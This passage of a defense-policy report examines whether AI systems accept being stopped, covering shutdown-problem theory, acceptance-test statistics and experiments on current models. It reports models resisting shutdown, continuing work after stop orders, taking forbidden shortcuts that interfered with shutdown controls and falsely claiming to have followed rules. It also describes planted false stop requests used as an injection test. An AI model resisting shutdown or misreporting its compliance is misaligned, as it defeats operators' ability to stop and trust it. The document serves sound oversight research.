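A buyer can ask the contractor to train a controller with and without interruptions and compare the results. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) provide a model for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers, some with a run-time assurance monitor and some without, and repeated each setup with 10 random seeds. They then tested the controllers with the monitor on and off, and concluded that training with a monitor always risks making the controller dependent on it.

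For the patrol drone, the contractor could train ten controllers with random stops near the gate and ten without. The stops should be unrelated to danger, and both groups should get the same amount of uninterrupted practice. Testers would then freeze all 20 controllers and run each through the same 100 simulated patrols without stops.

| Result for the group trained with stops | Likely explanation |
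|---|---|
| Watches the gate as often as the other group | No sign of adaptation |
| Watches the gate less | It learned to avoid stops |
| Watches the gate more | It learned to seek stops |
| Performs worse along the whole fence | Stops disrupted its training, or it came to depend on them |

The buyer also needs a threshold that allows for chance. If the gate takes up 6 of the fence's 60 segments, a drone flying steady laps spends 10% of its time there. Suppose this share has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across training runs. The difference between two averages of ten runs then has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45 points. A drop from 10% to 8% would be strong evidence of avoidance, but a drop to 9.5% could easily be due to chance.

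The contract should specify the comparison in advance, because interruptions can change a controller in harmless ways. *Learning When to Act* (2026) found that a controller trained with run-time assurance stayed within a compact, high-reward set of states, while one trained without it ranged over more states and earned less reward per step. So a difference in flight paths would not by itself show that a drone was avoiding its operator.

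Testers should also repeat the patrols with stops and check whether the drone flies behind buildings that block the operator's radio. For a language-model agent, training 20 copies from scratch would cost far too much, but a developer could repeat only the last stage of training, with and without records of interrupted tasks.

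## Corrigibility: whether a planning system accepts being stopped

The governable principle requires the Department to be able to stop a system, through either a person or a mechanism. A system that plans toward goals is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown and not work against them. An external off switch satisfies the principle only if such a system does not interfere with it, so the Department may be unable to stop a system that is not corrigible.

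The depot's guard commander could stop the language-model agent that sorts the patrol drone's alerts by typing an order or by having the server end the program. A typed order works only if the agent reads it and complies. Ending the program doesn't require the agent's cooperation at that moment, but the agent could prevent the shutdown beforehand by changing the server's settings, if it has permission, or by writing reports that keep the commander from noticing a problem.

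### Which systems the question concerns

The question of whether a system accepts being stopped doesn't arise for fixed automation. A homing weapon with hand-written rules may fail to stop because of a broken receiver or a software bug, but it cannot foresee a stop order and act to prevent it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider it straightforward to make simple systems shut down at the press of a button.

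It may arise for trained controllers, which can learn to avoid interruption, but only until engineers freeze their weights.

Agents that plan have an incentive to resist being stopped, because they can work out, even in a new situation, that a stop would leave their task unfinished. They can do this without ever having been interrupted and without fearing death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This doesn't prove that every planning agent will resist. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on can serve one goal while defeating another.

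### Five criteria for an off switch

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility broadly. A corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other systems.

To make the problem precise, they reduced it to a single shutdown button. Let U_N be a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that measures the agent's normal work, and let U_S be one that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five criteria:

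1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The obvious method is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does, but this fails unless the two scores are balanced. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 1 point of work, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the agent's expected total.

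| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 20 points | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| Adjusted to match normal work | **10.0** | 9.0 | 9.0 |

If the agent's objective gives shutdown too little value, the agent interferes with attempts to stop it, and if the objective gives shutdown too much value, the agent tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving until an operator reacts.

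### Utility indifference

The last row of the table uses a method called utility indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced it with the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed removing that reason by making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

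In Soares and colleagues' version, a is the action that the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and E stands for expected value:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The adjustment f(a) is the value of the work the agent would have done minus the value it gets for shutting down. In the example, shutdown is worth 2 points, so leaving the button alone gives f(a) = 10 − 2 = 8. Shutting down is then worth 2 + 8 = 10 points, the same as working. Interfering loses a point of work, which lowers both outcomes to 9, so the agent has no reason to interfere. When someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f(a) doesn't depend on what it does afterward.

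Soares and colleagues then showed why indifference isn't enough. An indifferent agent acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up even a little work to ensure that the systems it builds obey shutdown commands. If the depot's agent could write a helper program that ran slightly faster without a stop function, it would leave the function out. Similarly, an indifferent drone would not spend fuel staying near a safe landing site in case someone ordered it down.

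The method also rewards the agent for manipulating when its button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's work yields 10 points or nothing. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of work, given an unpressed button, would be 10 points. The formula credits the agent with the same 10 points when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

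Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a repair called causal indifference. Their agent maximizes

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)]

where R^N and R^S are the scores for normal work and shutdown, and H is the person's instruction, 1 for continue and 0 for stop. The term "do" means that the calculation sets the instruction from outside, whatever the agent or the coin has done. The arm then gains nothing, because the coin still lands heads only half the time. The shutdown score also counts in full, so the agent has a reason not to build disobedient helpers.

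The proof assumes that some obedient course of action exists and that indifference ensures "vigilance", which means roughly that the person stays informed enough to order a stop when one is needed. The experience of the Patriot crews shows that such vigilance is a lot to assume.

Specifying U_S is also difficult. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent that controls heavy construction machinery should do when it receives a shutdown signal. Halting every machine at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the half-built structure would require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Engineers face the same problem when they choose a safe state for a drone, but an agent with many tasks in progress may need a different safe state for each.

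### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants, rather than one that is indifferent to being switched off. The robot tries to do what the person wants. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

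Suppose the robot believes an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A person who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot gains 2 points by leaving its off switch alone, because the person's decision provides information the robot lacked.

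If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, some good actions stop and some bad ones go ahead. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, and the robot then does better by bypassing the person. An error rate of that size is plausible, because the civilians in the aircraft-identification test followed wrong AI advice about that often, although their task was different.

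Delay has the same effect as error. If a robot loses 2 points by waiting for an answer over a slow or jammed link, even a perfect operator is no longer worth consulting. A robot built on this logic would defer least when the link was bad and the operator overloaded, as is common in combat.

The robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about the action's value. If it were sure that the action was worth 7, deferring would be worth 7(1 − e), which is less than 7 for any error rate e above zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to keep its switch when the human is not fully rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) likewise describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

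Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider some refusals to defer acceptable. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Their mathematical model distinguishes an armed drone's operator from the toddler only by error rate, and the robot estimates that rate.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey objects that a programming error can corrupt such estimates. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game.) The robot defers because of its beliefs about what people want, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a bug makes the robot put the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 10%. By its own calculation, acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops deferring once the person's error rate, e, exceeds about 2%. The same bug thus makes the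 robot dangerous and less likely to accept being switched off. Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Run-time assurance rests on similar reasoning.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies how the incentive to avoid shutdown changes when the human and the machine have different information. For example, a drone's infrared camera may show a warm engine where its operator sees only a plywood decoy. The operator then has good reason to order the drone to stop, but the drone has evidence that the order is mistaken. The governable principle has no exception for a machine that is better informed than its operator.

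### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tries to show exactly why the problem is hard. He proves three theorems about agents that satisfy "innocuous-seeming conditions", such as preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. Such agents will often try to control whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. In the first theorem, an agent that can influence the button and prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably choose to prevent shutdown.

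An agent has a stronger incentive to avoid being stopped when it gives more weight to future reward. If it earns 1 point per step and each later step counts for 90% of the one before, running forever is worth 10 points. If each later step counts for 99%, running forever is worth 100 points, so the agent would sacrifice up to ten times as many points to stay on.

Thorstad accepts most of the conditions but questions how far the result applies. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to stop once asked. He compares this to a dog that would like to eat something foul from the pavement but drops it on command. This is a fair criticism of inferring catastrophe from the theorem, which is Thorstad's main concern. It is less reassuring for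 a program office, which would need evidence that its agent cares about people's wishes.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. A POST agent has preferences between two lives of 10 steps, but none between a life of 10 steps and one of 20. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

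Thornley argues that this lack of preference would not lead the agent to flip a coin over whether to resist shutdown. He points out that, in the real world, either choice leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Resisting only shifts the odds and usually takes resources or effort, which a competent agent does not use to shift the odds between outcomes it has no preference among. His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

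| Choice | Clips if shut down early | Clips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown, while a POST agent compares the options separately for each run length. The POST agent allows shutdown because doing so gives it 1 clip instead of 0 if the run is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long. The proposal's main attraction is that this works even though the agent's goal is useless to people. However, the proof assumes that the agent gives something up by resisting. It also covers only shutdown, whereas corrigibility includes accepting changes and repairing safety measures.

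Another worry is that agents with gaps in their preferences can be exploited by "money pumps", series of trades that leave them paying for something they could have had for free, and that they might fill in the gaps to protect themselves. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences, in a version of the off-switch game where the machine can block its shutdown, cause it, or defer.

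Thorstad's strongest objection is that a neutral agent performs worse, because it gives up opportunities, however valuable, that it could reach only by running longer. For a military drone, the loss depends on what counts as the end of a run. If destruction counts, a neutral drone would have no reason to spend fuel avoiding a missile. Its designers would have to define a run so that only an operator's stop ended it, and then make sure the drone learned that distinction.

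### Training for neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train such agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. The constant λ was 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9⁻² = 1.23 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose at random and then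 collect as much as possible.

The method worked well on grids the agents had not seen. Neutrality, measured by how evenly an agent spreads its choices, was 0.75 and 0.77 for two reinforcement-learning methods and 0.96 for a language model. Usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collected for the run length it chose, was 0.74, 0.75 and 1.0 respectively. The reinforcement-learning agents scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, perhaps because the randomness kept them from memorizing the training grids. But this measure ignores coins an agent could have reached only by running longer, which is the loss that concerns Thorstad.

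A harder test let language models pay to influence when shutdown would occur. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post about the same work, training cut the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell almost to zero. These are large improvements, but an agent that still interferes 23% of the time falls far short of the patrol drone's standard of 99 successful stops in 100.

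### One reward or several

Another response is to score obedience and useful work separately. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off and receive a reward of 0 forever, or tamper with its rewards and receive a constant reward from then on that is more than twice the highest genuine one. An agent that only maximizes its total reward would therefore tamper rather than switch itself off.

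The result applies to the whole class, so it doesn't rule out a corrigible agent in a particular environment where tampering is impossible. For instance, a contractor could keep the reward calculation on a separate computer or stop training before delivery.

Nayebi proposes giving the agent several separate values in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and keeping the off switch accessible come before truthfulness and limiting side effects, and the task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. The agent still has to learn what counts as deference, and if it learns this wrongly, the mistaken definition would also get the highest priority. Soares and colleagues had also warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs", because an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

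Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a safety layer around an agent that maximizes utility, and proves that the layer works in a large class of non-hostile environments. The proof doesn't cover hostile ones, which is a serious limitation for a weapon, since an enemy may try to break the layer. Holtman also notes that an agent that learns from people's corrections has an incentive to manipulate those people into removing the barriers to a higher score.

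### How often current models obey

None of these proofs describes today's language models, which developers train without an explicit utility function, so researchers have to study their behavior by experiment. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues took records of software work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, six wordings of the request and 150 tasks or sessions, with ten interruptions for each wording. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator, much as a drone authenticates a stop command.

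The models failed to stop when ordered in 0.8% of tests on code-repair tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stopped at least 99% of the time on all three sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly missed that standard on one set, and the other three models missed it by more. If 1,000 agents were ordered to stop, even a failure rate of 0.3% would leave about three still working.

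Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check and planted false stop requests in files the models read as part of their work. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | False requests obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
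| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a way to verify the sender, a model that readily obeys its operator tends to obey an impostor too. An enemy who could insert a sentence into a report might then stop the depot's agent without access to its controls. Fable 5 resisted nearly all the false requests, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the signature check, it obeyed every genuine request in these tasks. Authentication is therefore as important for an agent as for a drone. However, the false requests appeared only in the runs without the check, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check protects against them.

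Compliance also depended on how the request was worded. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with 6.1% of all requests. A tester who used only one wording could easily miss such a weakness. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

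These tests covered only software work, and each examined the response to one request to stop while blocking any further commands. They measured whether a model agrees to stop, but they cannot show whether it would try to prevent people from asking it to stop.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured a wider range of behavior. It tested ten models on office and computing tasks in which a forbidden shortcut could help. In some tasks, the shortcut interfered with a shutdown or maintenance control. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%), including trials of task variants where the rules were vague or allowed the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

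Blocking the permitted route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the models that the task was critical had no effect. Some models also falsely reported that they had followed the rules, which would mislead an operator who relied on those reports.

### Confused instructions or learned goals

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found much higher rates of resistance in an experiment that Thorstad describes. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

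One explanation is that the models had conflicting instructions, since their users had asked them to finish the problems and nobody had said that shutdown came first. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

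According to Thorstad, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that.

Biyani and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Among the failures on command-line tasks, the most common stated reason, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious. Some models also misread requests. When warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

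Some failures persisted despite clear instructions, which is the first evidence that learned goals contribute to them. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. In about a quarter of failures in those sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. On the code-repair tasks, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end, as expected if an almost finished task is harder to abandon.

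Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add evidence that a shortcut's usefulness affects whether models take it, apart from whether it is permitted. When the rules allowed a shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. A model that merely misunderstood its instructions would have no reason to do so more often when the misunderstanding was useful. But the researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions.

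Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár also argue on theoretical grounds that a trained model may be unlikely to prefer shutdown in a new situation. Suppose the model is equally likely to have learned any reward that fits its training examples, and it can now either shut down or move to one of nine lasting alternatives. For a patient agent, swapping two values turns each reward that makes shutdown the best choice into nine others that don't, so the chance that the model prefers shutdown is at most one in ten. Thorstad rejects the starting assumption because models generalize from familiar cases to new ones. A model that has learned to obey stop requests at one task will probably obey many of them at another, although Qwen's failure rates of 0.9% on code repair and 11.7% on command-line work show that this obedience can weaken between tasks.

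The evidence fits a learned tendency to finish tasks much better than it fits a desire to survive. Training that rewards completed work could easily produce such a tendency, and unclear instructions let it affect the system's behavior. An operator whose agent sends another order after a stop command has the same problem whatever the cause. A buyer will probably need both clearer commands and different training to address both causes.

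### Training a model to accept oversight

Developers also try to instill acceptance of oversight directly. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. The constitution mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, though it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Its main reason for putting safety first is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it.

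That reasoning resembles an ideal that Soares and colleagues described in 2015 but did not know how to formalize: a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed". They distrusted adding penalties to an agent that still has a reason to resist, because it would look for forms of resistance that the penalties did not cover. An agent that accepted the reason for oversight would have no reason to look for them.

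It is harder to establish that training makes a planning system accept being stopped, and Thornley gives four reasons for doubt. Developers may reward the wrong behavior. Even if they reward the right behavior, the model may learn something else, and nobody can yet check what it has learned. A capable model might also begin to work against its training partway through. Fable 5's results show that a trained model can comply almost perfectly under one protocol and much less well under another, so a buyer has to test the model with the commands and software that its troops will use.

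The word "appropriate" also matters, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who may control Claude. A model could accept oversight in general and still misjudge whether a particular guard commander has the authority to stop it. The contract for the depot's agent would therefore have to specify whose signature makes a stop order valid, and what the agent should do if its developer and its commander give it conflicting orders.

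## What acceptance testing can verify

A buyer can verify some parts of the governable principle before taking delivery of a system, but no amount of testing can verify others. Testers can show that the depot's patrol drone obeys a stop command it has received, but not that it will notice a kind of mistake nobody has thought to list. Tests can partly verify several other requirements, but the results hold only in conditions like those of the tests.

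### Who tests what

The program office, which manages the purchase, writes the requirements into the contract. The contractor and government testers both run developmental tests, then operational testers run theirs. Acceptance decisions can use all these results, though in large programs much of the operational testing happens after the first units arrive.

Department of Defense Directive (DoDD) 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, leaves testing to the armed services and divides oversight among three offices. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards in realistic conditions. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on making AI requirements testable.

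Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that the tests covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. None of this applies to the patrol drone because it is unarmed, which makes the program office's own acceptance tests more important.

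### The rules for weapons

The directive's testing section covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the Department buys it. Testers must try the weapon against "adaptive adversaries" and analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed but which arises from the way a system's parts interact. They must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data. The section includes no test of the stop command and no numbers. Instead, the directive makes the under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

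The Coons-Reed bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate, copies much of this section but makes two changes that affect governability. It adds deactivation to what testing must cover, and it requires a "clear ability" to deactivate functions where the directive requires "clear procedures". Somebody would have to demonstrate that ability, while an inspector can confirm a procedure by reading the operator's handbook. The bill also makes DOT&E responsible for every covered system, including systems the office doesn't oversee now.

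That would be a lot of work for DOT&E, which Hegseth ordered in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions, and the Department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Reed, who later cosponsored the bill, warned that so few people might be unable to oversee critical programs adequately. The services still run the tests, so the order mainly reduced the number of independent reviewers. Reed's concern seems especially strong for AI, because testing methods are still changing and a service may want its new weapon too much to judge it strictly.

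The directive also requires safety engineering under Military Standard 882E (MIL-STD-882E), which rates hazards by severity and probability. Because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, the standard also rates how much control the software has over a hazard. Software gets the highest rating if it can cause an accident without leaving time for anyone or anything to intervene. An independent safety mechanism that has time to act lowers the rating and can reduce the analysis the software needs, so a contractor has a practical reason to build a good stop function.

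### The rules for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including unarmed ones. Testers must evaluate all five ethical principles, including "governable". The manual refers them for specifics to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of assessment questions and software tools that the Department's AI office released in 2023. The manual's own list is more concrete and includes how often a system performs unintended tasks, and whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm to the mission.

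Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. This prevents a supplier from tuning an anomaly detector to the test. Testers are supposed to seek contract terms that give them the developer's training data and trained models. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that many methods from AI research don't suit defense programs because one organization builds the system and another tests it.

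The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. At the depot, it covers the drone's recognition software but not the controller that flies the drone or the language-model agent that sorts its alerts. Those are the two components that might learn to avoid interruption or resist correction. The Department plans to extend the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

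Two guidebooks offer more detail. Guidebooks give advice, while instructions and manuals set requirements (Jordan and Sparrow, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists what a test strategy needs for a governable system: ways to diagnose undesired behavior, estimate the potential for more of it, evaluate how people and the AI work together, and assess the means of stopping the system. Its list of ethical principles includes "governable" but omits "equitable".

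The guidebook's advice on governability is inconsistent. It says that establishing governability is mainly a matter of testing how people and machines work together, which a well-designed test program can readily do, but a few pages earlier it warns that "quantifiable metrics are not well established" for the principles. The first claim is reasonable for the stop command and the operator's response, because testers can time both. The warning applies to the machine's ability to detect unintended consequences, which has no accepted measure.

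The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act physically, such as the drone, but excludes decision aids that don't, such as the depot's agent. The AI guidebook discusses generative models but describes testing them as still at an early stage.

A newer instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, covers software in general. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), each part of the Department must verify before deployment that an AI capability meets its performance benchmarks. A human must also approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. For example, if the drone's contractor used a coding agent to revise the stop function, a person would have to approve the change.

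The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the White House's June 2026 memorandum as requiring systems that people can cut off as soon as they go wrong, but cautions that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The memorandum ordered standardized test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Agencies had to submit them to two White House officials, who would review them before publication "where appropriate". It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline, and some of the methods may be classified, in which case contractors who aren't allowed to read them couldn't design systems to meet them.

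Britain's rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. Of the five British principles, "responsibility" is the closest to "governable". It requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

### How many trials are enough

None of these documents gives the number of trials needed to show that a drone obeys its stop command, but the arithmetic is simple. Let R be the drone's reliability, the share of stop commands it would obey in the long run. If the trials are independent, the drone passes n of them in a row with probability Rⁿ. Testers choose n so that a drone at the minimum acceptable reliability would have only a small chance, 1 − C, of passing them all. C is the confidence level. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C gives

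n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a reliability of 0.99 at 95% confidence, the result is 298.1, so the drone needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Reliability to show | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

Each additional nine of required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the amount of testing by about ten. The confidence level describes the test rather than the drone. At 95% confidence, a drone that falls short of the required reliability has less than a 5% chance of passing.

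The patrol drone's contract requires success "in at least 99 of 100 trials", but running exactly 100 trials is too weak a test. A drone that obeys only 97% of commands would pass it 19% of the time, while a drone that obeys exactly 99% would fail it 26% of the time. With one failure in 100 trials, testers can show a reliability of only about 0.953 at 95% confidence. To show 0.99 at the same confidence, they need 473 trials if they allow one failure, or 628 if they allow two.

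A drone with a reliability of 0.99 would pass the 299-trial test only 5% of the time, and even one with 0.999 would pass only 74% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, the contractor has to build a drone about a hundred times less likely to fail than the contract requires.

For failures that occur over time, testers count hours instead of trials. If the contract allows one breach of the corridor per 1,000 flight hours, testers need 2,996 hours without a breach to be 95% confident that the system meets that limit. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would take more than five weeks. False alarms are easier to test because the contract allows more of them, one per 20 hours. Four or fewer in 200 hours would give the same confidence.

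### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Suppose the drone's receiver overheats on hot days, which make up 5% of the year. If testers run all 299 trials on one mild afternoon, the drone can pass every one and still fail to respond to its operator 18 days a year. For any fault that depends on the day's weather, that afternoon counts as a single trial. Testers would need 59 randomly chosen days to have a 95% chance of including a hot one.

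Testers also have to draw the trials from the same mix of conditions that the drone will meet in service. A perfect record in an empty field is little evidence of how the drone will behave near a fence lined with metal sheds that reflect radio signals. Testers should vary the drone's speed, battery level, position and flight mode, and use several drones from the production line instead of one carefully tuned prototype.

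Even a representative sample can miss a rare condition. If one patrol in 1,000 involves a combination of conditions that makes the stop command fail, 299 random trials have only a 26% chance of including it. The failure would seldom matter if the combination arose only by chance, but an enemy who discovered the combination could cause it every night.

For this reason, the Department of Defense's AI guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Learned software can fail sharply after a tiny change in its input, so a standard plan that tests selected points and assumes smooth behavior between them tends to make the software look more predictable than it is. Testers search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test. Those results can't go into the formula because they aren't a random sample. Ten failures show that ten weaknesses exist, but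 they don't show how often those weaknesses will occur.

### Why flight tests need help

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and other factors can easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testing a billion of them at one a minute would take about 1,900 years. The guidebook advises combining several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the patrol drone, proofs, bench tests and simulations can each cover something that flight tests can't.

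Proof works best on small programs. Suppose the stop function's response depends on ten flight modes, four states of the radio link, six battery levels and whether the drone is on the ground. That makes 10 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 480 combinations, and a verification program can check them all. It can't check every image the drone's camera might capture.

On a bench, testers can connect the drone's real flight computer to simulated sensors and send it one stop command a second, finishing 29,956 trials in just over eight hours. The inputs must vary, however, because a program that responds correctly to one exact sequence will normally do so every time. According to the AI guidebook, software doesn't wear out, and its defects don't follow the usual failure-rate statistics. A bench result therefore shows how the software handles a particular mix of inputs, but it can't predict failures the way test hours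 on a motor can.

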